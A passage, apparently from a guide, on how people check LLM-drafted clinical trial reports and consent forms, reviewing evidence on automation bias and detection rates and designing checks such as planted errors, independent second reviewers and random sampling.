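A checker can find some errors by comparing the draft with its source. She can find others only by comparing two parts of the draft, or by starting from the results and looking for what the draft leaves out.

| Error | Example from the blood-pressure trial | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The text gives 41 cases of dizziness and the table 14 | Compare the text with the table |
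| Invented or misused reference | The cited paper exists but tested a different drug | Open the paper and find the relevant passage |
| Contradiction between sections | The summary gives 12 weeks of treatment and the methods 16 | Compare every mention of the same fact |
| Unsupported causal wording | "The drug prevented strokes", when one participant on the drug and three on placebo had one | Ask whether the design and the analysis support the verb |
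| Missing unfavourable result | The report omits that kidney function worsened on the drug | Start from the planned outcomes and the tables, and look for each in the text |

Checking a reference involves confirming that it exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. ICMJE makes people responsible for full and appropriate citations and does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source. Journals have retracted papers over invented references, but citing a real paper that does not support the sentence can do the same damage, and the error takes longer to find.

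Changes in the strength of a claim are easy to miss because the sentence stays close to the truth. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors of this kind in research manuscripts, for example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". In a trial paper, "may reduce" can become "reduces" between the results and the abstract. A checker should therefore compare the two sentences with each other, as well as each with its table.

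Checking a draft claim by claim cannot reveal a result that the draft omits. To find omissions, the checker has to start with a list of the planned outcomes and important safety findings and look for each one in the text. Under ICH guidelines, which provide much of this list, conclusions on efficacy should consider the primary and secondary outcomes, and conclusions on safety should pay particular attention to deaths, other serious events, and events that led participants to change their dose or stop treatment.

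Even then, a result may be present but hard to find. If the worsening kidney function appears only in an appendix while the summary describes the drug as well tolerated, the checker can tick the result off the list, but she still has to decide whether the summary alone would mislead a reader.

### "Dizziness was uncommon and similar between groups"

Suppose the LLM summarizes the 14 cases on the drug and 9 on placebo as "Dizziness was uncommon and similar between groups." The sentence contains no numbers, so software that compares numbers would pass it. The physician who reviews it has to judge whether "uncommon" and "similar" are accurate.

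The word "uncommon" is hard to defend for dizziness, which affected 7.0% of participants on the drug. ICH gives "at least 1 percent of the treated group" as an example of the rate for relatively common events, which belong in a summary table in the body of the report.

The word "similar" is harder to judge. Dizziness was about 1.6 times as frequent on the drug (7.0%) as on placebo (4.5%), but with only 23 cases in total, this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 fewer cases per 100 people on the drug to 7 more. The trial therefore establishes neither that the drug causes dizziness nor that the rates are similar. If the true difference were 2.5 percentage points, about 2,500 more people would have dizziness for every 100,000 who took the drug.

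The physician also knows that blood pressure drugs can cause dizziness, so she has a reason to take the difference seriously. Before accepting "similar", she could check whether the cases on the drug were more severe, began soon after the first dose or led to falls. She could also look for other cases of dizziness that the coder recorded as vertigo.

Another physician might reasonably keep the word "similar", for example because all the cases were mild and no one fell. The safest way to avoid the dispute is to give the figures: "Dizziness occurred in 14 of 200 participants on the drug (7.0%) and 9 of 200 on placebo (4.5%)." The report could add that the trial was too small to rule out an increase. It should not replace "similar" with "the drug caused dizziness", because the data do not establish that.

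### How many errors AI drafts contain

The most relevant test of AI-drafted study reports took place at Pfizer between August and October 2023. *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six technology companies used LLMs to write the safety sections of 22 study reports within 24 hours. Raters at Pfizer, who did not know which company had produced which text, checked whether the tables supported each claim.

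The companies differed most in factual accuracy and less on automated measures, such as how many words and numbers a draft shared with the original report. The measure of shared numbers ignored where each number appeared. If a report listed 14 cases of dizziness on the drug and 9 on placebo, a draft that swapped the two numbers would have scored perfectly. One company trained a small model, LLaMA 7B, on Pfizer's reports. The model's automated scores improved, but it produced hallucinations and incorrect summaries. Landman and colleagues recommend giving factual accuracy more weight than similarity to the original text.

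The study gives scores rather than error counts, so a sponsor can't use it to estimate how many errors to expect in a report. The companies could use nothing newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, and current models would probably do better.

The most useful step for checkers may be to correct tables after software has read them and before the LLM writes any text. Some companies had people do this, and the extracted data became much more accurate. A mistake in a table can spread to every sentence based on it, so correcting the table once is easier than correcting each sentence. Sponsors can also avoid some of these mistakes by giving the LLM structured data in which each value has a label. In *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026), an LLM given a table of participants' characteristics in this form got every number in its summary right. That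 result supports supplying data this way, but one summary of one table is not enough evidence to stop checking the numbers.

The clearest error count for consent forms comes from ordinary treatment, not trials. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, researchers at a Beijing hospital compared consent texts by physicians with texts that DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote for the same 70 patients. Three rheumatologists scored the texts blind, giving the LLM's a median score of 60 and the physicians' 50. But when the researchers traced the information to its sources, they found hallucinations in 27.1% of the LLM's texts and none in the physicians'. The two sets did not differ significantly in other inaccuracies or in omissions.

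Although the rheumatologists were experts, they preferred the LLM's set of texts, which contained invented information. The LLM's texts scored higher on risks, benefits and alternatives, and a text that includes more information may well deserve a higher score for content. Physicians asked by a sponsor to rate AI-drafted consent forms could therefore give excellent ratings to forms that contain false statements.

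LLMs can also weaken a consent form by simplifying it. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, researchers used ChatGPT-4o to simplify liver surgery consent forms from seven South Korean institutions. The forms became easier to read, but specialists rated the descriptions of risks lower, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*. A trial's consent form could lose similar detail if "fainting, which may cause falls and fractures" became "feeling faint". Its readability score would improve, but a participant with weak bones would not learn about the risk of fractures, which mattered most to her.

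Error rates vary across these documents. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. There seem to be no published error rates for AI-drafted safety narratives, so a sponsor that wants to use an LLM for them would have to measure the LLM's accuracy itself.

### Time saved after checking

Landman and co-authors at Pfizer forecast that LLMs would reduce the time needed by 20% at first and by up to 50% after further development, but the published account of the competition does not include measurements of how long people took to write or check the text.

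A claim that an LLM saves time can be accurate but leave out most of the work if it counts only drafting. In an invented example, a medical writer takes 40 hours to draft a study report and colleagues take 10 hours to check it. With an LLM, preparing the draft takes 4 hours, but checking and rewriting it takes 26. Drafting time falls by 90%, while total time falls by 40%, from 50 hours to 30. Omitting the 10 hours spent checking the human draft would understate the saving.

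*Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* reports checking time for simpler texts, leaflets on 15 topics about jaw disorders. Clinicians took an average of 18.5 minutes to rewrite a text themselves and 5.1 minutes to review an LLM's draft. The reviewed drafts were as accurate as the clinicians' own texts, so the clinicians do not seem to have saved time by checking carelessly.

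A clinician can check a short leaflet largely from her own knowledge, but she has to compare a study report with its sources, because nobody knows from memory how many of 200 participants had dizziness. At a minute per claim, checking a report with 900 claims would take 15 hours, however quickly the LLM wrote it. Software could shorten the checking of numbers, but not of claims that need judgement.

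The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) covers AI-written medical reports, mainly in imaging. It looks at corrections and editing burden as well as reporting time, and describes the existing evidence on safety, human oversight and workflow as sparse and inconsistent. A sponsor considering a vendor's claim should ask for the same measures and the number of errors left after the check. Without them, the sponsor can't tell whether the tool saves time or its users have stopped checking the draft against the tables.

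## How reliably people catch the errors of automated tools

In experiments, people checking automated output have corrected from about a fifth to about four fifths of its errors, depending on the person and the type of error. Many were physicians reading scans or diagnosing written cases. Very few were doing trial work, so any figure for clinical research is partly extrapolated.

### Complacency and bias

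Suppose an AI tool has flagged odd values in the blood-pressure trial for six months, and its flags have nearly always been right. If the data manager therefore stops scanning the unflagged values, he is showing automation complacency. A coder shows automation bias if she accepts a tool's suggestion of "dizziness" for a participant who said "the room was spinning", even though she knows that vertigo fits better.

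A coder who acts on a tool's wrong advice makes an error of commission. A data manager who leaves a mistyped reading in the database because the tool did not flag it makes an error of omission, which means failing to act because the tool gave no warning. Both terms describe what the person does, so a gap in an AI-drafted text is not an error of omission in this sense.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias leads to errors in both cases and that it overlaps with complacency because attention is central to both. The database doesn't show whether a coder who accepted a wrong term misjudged the participant's words or never read them.

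### Why reviewers miss errors

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A data manager with 60 open queries and a reliable tool has a good reason to work on the queries, because most checks of the tool would find nothing and skipping them does little harm until the tool fails.

People also question a tool's accuracy less once they believe it is right at least 70% of the time, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which cites research by Campbell and colleagues. Most tools in regular use probably exceed that threshold, since a sponsor would be unlikely to keep one that got 30% of its adverse event codes wrong.

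According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's error when the tool has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks, and their shift is ending. The paper also reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In a trial, the equivalent would be a value without a flag or an adverse event that the tool labels non-serious.

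Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones, because someone who has found nothing for a long time expects to find nothing and searches less thoroughly. A reviewer who checks one statement a minute encounters an error about every 50 minutes if 2% of the statements are wrong, but only about every 17 hours if 0.1% are.

A suggestion can mislead even someone who is paying full attention. People tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem in people who check the codes someone else has given to interview answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) apply this work to AI. They say a checker may accept an existing answer because it takes less effort, because she trusts or likes its source, or because she assumes the system follows some logic when it has simply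 made a mistake.

People defer more to an AI tool when its output is hard to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. Reviewers would therefore be more likely to defer to a tool on whether the drug caused a rash than on the dose a participant took. The fluent, confident wording of LLMs may also increase deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

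### Reviews from before LLMs

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automated and decision support systems. Both novices and experts were complacent, and simple practice did not eliminate their complacency. Automation bias also occurred in both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Both individuals and teams showed this bias, which matters in trials because sponsors often rely on several people reviewing the same output.

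For *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved, concentrating on health care but including other fields. In most of the research, clinical decision support improved performance overall, but users often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, according to *Automation bias* (2026), a summary on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care. This increase is relative, so if physicians made 20 wrong decisions in 100 cases without advice, they would make about 25 with wrong advice.

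Goddard and colleagues list training among the measures that reduce automation bias, while Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent it. Both could be right, since training may reduce the bias without eliminating it. Experience with the task, trust in the tool, workload and time pressure also influenced the bias.

*Black Box Warning* describes a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms a computer had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. The clinicians still caught a larger share of the errors than participants did in most of the experiments on diagnosis. They could read the heart tracing themselves, and they knew that a real patient would get the drugs.

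### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and thought it came from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

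| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Average out of the 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

Very experienced radiologists rated images correctly despite a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. They were also less likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

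The drop from about 80% to 20% combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, because the radiologists had right advice on the images behind the 80% figure. If, hypothetically, an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the images correctly without advice, right advice would have raised her score by 20 percentage points and wrong advice would have lowered it by 40.

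In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below baseline, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also reports that correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

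In another mammography study, researchers tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The wrong suggestions seem to have reduced how much of the evidence they examined, and may also have affected how they judged it. An investigator might likewise examine less of a patient record that a matching tool has marked as ineligible, or might not open it at all.

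### Physicians with wrong advice from an LLM

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians who had learned about AI would still follow its mistakes. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately added errors to three of the six.

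| Result | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference of 14 points came from the three cases in which one group had flawed advice, and that group must have scored about 28 points lower on them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The effect on those participants was therefore probably larger.

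These physicians were still susceptible to the tool's errors after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial was also small, with results for 44 physicians, although its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested whether seeing an LLM's reasoning helps physicians. They answered first without the LLM, again with its response, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The estimate of this effect is extremely imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to almost 5,900. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a physician who was right at first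 was right to ignore the LLM. The physicians tended to rate biased responses neutrally or negatively, so some apparently noticed a problem.

In a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who also saw cues about the recommendations' reliability scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. Both groups received flawed advice, so the trial did not measure how much harm that advice did.

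### Checking drafted messages

Correcting text that an LLM has written is a different task from diagnosing a case with an LLM's advice. Biro and colleagues tested correction in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the replies before "sending" them, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

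According to a summary by epocrates, the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not address the errors adequately. If those ranges describe the four drafts, 5 to 7 physicians corrected each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. Of the participants, 75% considered the drafts safe and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload.

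Because 7 to 9 physicians sent a given draft unedited but 13 to 15 left its error at least partly in place, several must have edited the text and still missed the error or only partly corrected it. They may have changed the tone or added a greeting. A sponsor that sees many edits in an AI-drafted safety narrative therefore can't assume that someone compared the narrative with the participant's record.

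### Checking extracted values

Beck and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, and their task resembles data extraction for a systematic review. They recruited 2,784 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report, a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the rules for deciding whether the value was right. The researchers wrote the errors by hand, based on mistakes LLMs had made on the same material.

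How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. The last column gives a similar error from clinical research.

| Error in the suggested value | Share of checks that caught it | Similar error in clinical research |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% | A blood pressure of 184 instead of 148 |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% | The reading from visit 3 entered for visit 4 |
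| Number that breaks the definition | 31% | A standard error entered as a standard deviation |

The participants missed most errors of the third type even though the rules were on the screen. They could catch a mistyped number by finding the matching cell, but to catch a number that broke the definition, they had to understand what the cell contained. The same difficulty can lead people to reject a correct value. In one table, the AI's value was right, but to recognise this, participants had to know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% judged it correctly.

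Some expected effects did not appear. Each person checked ten values, and the first three were either all correct or all wrong. Which of the two a person saw made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy either, though it was only £0.75. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have examined each value on its own.

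The result for early accuracy is weak evidence against complacency, because three good suggestions, in a set that took people about nine minutes on average, are a much shorter record than six months of reliable flags. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions but did not compare this with a different start, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly trust builds.

The extra effort of correcting a rejected value had a small effect. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer values. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy (68%) was about the same as the others' (66%).

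Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or sex. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct values. The researchers asked about attitudes a week before the task, and fewer than half of the participants answered. The link between attitudes and accuracy is a correlation, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better results.

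Time spent on a value was a poor sign of whether someone had caught an error. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on correct ones. Slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers had adjusted for other differences, but they also rejected more correct values.

### How far these results apply to clinical research

Literature screeners make many mistakes without AI. In 25 systematic reviews, 85 people made 329,332 decisions on abstracts, and 10.76% were wrong, according to *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*. The rate ranged from 5.76% to 21.11%, depending on the clinical area and the type of question. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* reports that individual reviewers identified 47% to 90% of eligible studies in earlier research, while pairs missed at most about 1%.

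These figures are a baseline for human error and do not measure how screeners respond to an AI tool. Studies that include a tool usually measure the tool. For example, five teams screened the same abstracts in *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, but the aim was to measure the accuracy of machine-assisted screening, not how many of the tool's mistakes a person would catch. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* raises the concern that a record's place in an AI ranking could influence whether reviewers include it. For example, a reviewer may reject a borderline trial at record 900 that she would have kept at record 20.

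There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers gave screeners deliberately wrong AI decisions and counted how many they accepted. It is less clear whether anyone has done this with data managers, monitors or medical writers. The vendor's test of Octozi came close, but the discrepancies were planted in the trial data that reviewers judged, not in the tool's flags. Gartlehner and colleagues counted only the errors that remained after people checked Claude's extractions.

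The experiments on diagnosis apply best to trial tasks that need similar judgement, such as deciding whether a drug caused an event or whether a patient has symptomatic heart failure. They are a poor guide to checking a number against a table, because the checker can look up the correct answer and a radiologist can't. The physician reviewing the dizziness count, for example, can open the table of side effects and find 17. If she does, she will probably catch the error about as often as Beck's participants caught mistyped numbers, and perhaps more often, since she knows the subject. But she has to decide to open the table, whereas Beck's participants had the source on the same screen.

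Errors were also much more common in the experiments than a sponsor would tolerate. They affected 12 of the 40 main suggestions in the mammography experiment (30%), 4 of the 18 drafted replies (22%) and half of the cases in the flawed-advice group of Qazi's trial. If the AI tool in the blood-pressure trial is wrong 2% of the time, its reviewers will see far fewer errors. They may then check less carefully and catch a smaller share of the errors than the experiments suggest.

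However, trial staff have more at stake than volunteers working on invented cases, and they usually have more time and sources. The clinicians who were given misread electrocardiograms caught three quarters of the errors. A second reviewer may also help, though less if both work from the same AI summary.

### How many errors get past the reviewer

Three numbers determine how many of a tool's errors remain after a check:

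errors that pass = items × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

A more accurate tool can lead to more errors in the final report if reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose an LLM drafts a study report with 1,000 statements and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 20 errors misses 4. The sponsor then switches to a better model that gets only 1% wrong. If the reviewer has come to trust the tool and now catches only 40% of the 10 errors, 6 remain in the final report.

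The fall in the detection rate from 80% to 40% is an assumption. There is no measured figure to use instead, because none of these experiments followed the same reviewers while a tool improved. If reviewers catch 60% of the better model's 10 errors, 4 pass, the same number as before, and the sponsor is no better or worse off.

Halving a tool's error rate can increase the number of errors that pass only if the reviewer was catching more than half of them before. A reviewer who caught 30% of the errors, roughly the share the physicians caught in the drafted replies, would let 14 of the original 20 pass. The better model makes only 10 errors, so fewer would pass even if she stopped checking altogether.

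A single detection rate can also hide large differences between types of error. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, reviewers would miss between 3 and 4 of 20 mistyped numbers, but about 14 of 20 misapplied definitions. A sponsor that tested its reviewers only with mistyped numbers would therefore greatly overestimate how well they catch misapplied definitions.

The formula leaves out the mistakes that reviewers add. People sometimes reject sound output, and good advice doesn't always help them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that, in one randomised study, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. To count the errors in the final report, the sponsor also has to include the correct statements that the reviewer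 changed to wrong ones. If she did this to 1% of the 980 correct statements in the first draft, she would add about 10 errors, more than twice as many as the 4 she missed.

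## Designing a check that catches errors

How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on how the sponsor sets up the check. Most evidence on review designs comes from students and paid volunteers doing tasks that have little to do with medicine, so it is more useful for ruling out designs that sound effective but aren't than for predicting how well a design will work in a clinical trial.

### Judging before seeing the AI output

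*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested whether people resist wrong suggestions better if they have to think first. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the simpler designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In three other designs, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

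| Result for picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Requiring people to answer first, wait or click recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy they lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

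Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, which suggests that these designs made people slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply about 67% accuracy on the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% when its suggestion appeared immediately. If the tool were wrong only 2% of the time, the same rates would lower overall accuracy from about 71% to 66%. The trade-off is probably better for experts, who make fewer mistakes of their own.

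In the blood-pressure trial, the investigator could open the AI summary only after recording whether she thinks the drug caused a rash. A physician reviewing an AI-drafted report can't write the whole report first, but before reading the draft she could use only the tables to list the findings that the safety section has to contain.

### Putting the source next to the output

A reviewer is more likely to consult a source that is already on the screen, but many people ignore even a visible one. Participants accepted wrong suggestions about the meal while it was in full view. Skitka describes a similar result in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Students flew a simulated plane with an automated aid that told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and students followed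 an average of 3.9.

In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction for half of the participants and told some that they had to verify each one, but neither measure reduced errors. Teaching students about automation bias lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

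A reminder on every output doesn't help the reviewer decide which outputs to doubt. That may be why cues about reliability helped physicians in the 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, while a constant "Verify" reminder didn't help the students.

A better screen would make the reviewer use the source. It could show the hospital record next to an empty box, instead of next to the AI's blood pressure value and an "Accept" button. The coordinator would type the value she finds in the record, and the software would compare it with the AI's. For a standard deviation, the screen could also make her select what the number measures, because Beck's participants missed most errors of that kind even with the rules in front of them. This takes longer than clicking "Accept", so a sponsor would probably reserve it for values that affect safety or the main result.

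### Planting known errors

A sponsor can plant errors in the output to measure how often reviewers catch them during ordinary work. Airports do something similar with X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices.

In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article about drug manufacturing, Drapeau (2026) argues for testing reviewers on specific failures instead of general "AI awareness". He suggests testing whether they can detect an invented reference, an unsupported causal claim, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

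Suppose the sponsor adds 20 false statements to an AI-drafted study report. The reviewer catches 16 of them, along with 12 real errors. Her detection rate is 80%, so the draft probably had about 15 real errors (12 ÷ 0.8), of which about 3 remain. This estimate is rough because the sponsor planted only 20 errors. The 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so between 1 and 9 real errors could remain.

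The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to catch as the real ones. Beck's participants caught only 31% of misapplied definitions. If most of the real errors were of that kind, the draft could have had about 39 real errors, and 27 would remain. Planted errors should therefore imitate mistakes the tool has made, and should include omissions, such as a deleted side effect.

Planted errors should also be rare. Adding 20 errors to a report with 1,000 statements and 20 real errors doubles the error rate, and the reviewer may search harder than usual after finding the first few. Planting two errors in each of ten reports would give a more realistic result, though it would take longer.

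The sponsor should test data managers on a copy of the trial database, because a false blood pressure reading planted in the live one would be false trial data. If a real draft contains planted errors, someone has to keep a list of them and confirm that all of them are gone before anyone approves the text.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, together they catch 84% if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they miss the same errors.

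Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found that the pairs were just as likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid and to miss events it did not announce. But the partners were not independent, because they watched the same screen and received the same instructions. One partner, the co-pilot, also had multiplication problems to solve.

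People can also put less effort into a task they share. Skitka cites research in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A physician may leave the numbers to the statistician who will read the report after her, while he assumes that she has already checked them.

Literature screeners avoid this by deciding separately and then comparing their answers. Two reviewers of a study report could do the same with separate copies of the draft. One could check each sentence against the tables, while the other could start from the tables and look for each important result in the text.

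Comparing the reviewers' separate lists of errors also helps to estimate how many remain. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together they have found 14 different errors, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kind of error.

### A second model

A second AI model can check every output without getting tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both were trained on similar text or given the same badly converted table.

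Suppose an LLM extracts 1,000 values and gets 20 wrong. A second model gives a different answer for 10 of the 20, and also disagrees on 49 values that the first model got right. A person who carefully checks the 59 disagreements can correct 10 errors. A person who read all 1,000 values and caught 60% of the errors would correct 12, so checking only the disagreements corrects nearly as many errors while reading about 6% of the values.

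The other 10 errors are now harder to find because two models agree on them, so the sponsor should also have reviewers verify a random sample of the values on which the models agree. A sample of 300 from the 941 agreed values would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 10 errors, although the reviewers would still have to recognise it.

A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. A fixed rule that recalculates percentages won't misread a sentence the way an LLM does, and a model that reads the original page won't repeat an error introduced when the page was converted. A second LLM from another company may make fewer of the same mistakes as the first, but the sponsor has to measure this on verified data.

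### Limits on volume and pace

The evidence for limiting how much each person reviews is mostly indirect. Research links complacency to competing tasks and the end of a shift, but none of the experiments described here tested a daily limit on reviews. Even so, a sponsor can avoid impossible workloads, such as one working day to check a report that takes 15 hours.

Forcing reviewers to wait 30 seconds per record, as in the experiment with meals, would add almost 42 hours to the screening of 5,000 records, and they might not use the time to think. A sponsor would do better to reduce the number of items and measure how many planted errors reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. If they miss errors mainly at the end, the sponsor has a reason to shorten the shift.

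### Holding reviewers accountable

Telling people that they are accountable has produced mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on a simulated combat task with 52 students. Students whose decision aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability eliminated the difference.

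In an experiment with airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more. But the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Adding responsibility for checking to a job description might therefore change very little.

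How well people check also depends on what they think their superiors want. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note earlier research in which people made worse decisions because they anticipated someone else's preferences. A data manager whose boss complains about the number of queries may start dismissing correct flags. If the sponsor instead tells him what share of planted errors he caught, he has a reason to find errors and a way to tell whether he is improving.

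### What a clean sample proves

When people can't check everything, they may check a random sample. If a share *p* of all items is wrong, the chance that *n* sampled items are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore suggests an error rate of no more than 1%.

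In the screening example, the tool discarded 4,415 records, including 5 relevant ones. If the reviewers check 300 discarded records and find no relevant study, the upper bound of 1% still allows about 44 missed studies. The tool kept 95 relevant studies, so its sensitivity could be as low as 68%.

The sample is also likely to contain none of the 5 studies the tool missed. The reviewers read 6.8% of the pile, so each missed study has a 93.2% chance of being left out, and the chance that all 5 are left out is about 70% (0.932⁵). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 45% of the pile, or 1,990 records.

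These figures assume that the person checking the sample recognises every error in it. If she catches only a share *d* of them, the upper bound rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). For a single screener who misses 13% of relevant studies and finds none in a sample of 300, the upper bound is about 51 missed studies instead of 44. For misapplied definitions, of which checkers detect 31%, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.2% when they find no errors in 300 values.

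Sampling works much better for errors that a sponsor can tolerate in small numbers. To show that no more than 2% of its adverse-event labels are wrong, the limit it set, the blood-pressure company would need to verify about 150 labels and find no errors. If one label were wrong, it would need to verify about 240 in total to show the same thing.

The reviewers can also concentrate on records that the tool nearly kept. Suppose 4 of the 5 missed studies are among the 500 discarded records with the highest relevance scores. A random sample of 300 from those 500 would have a 97% chance of including at least one missed study. That sample would leave out the other 3,915 records, so the reviewers should add a smaller random sample from those.

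### Europe's draft rules for AI in manufacturing

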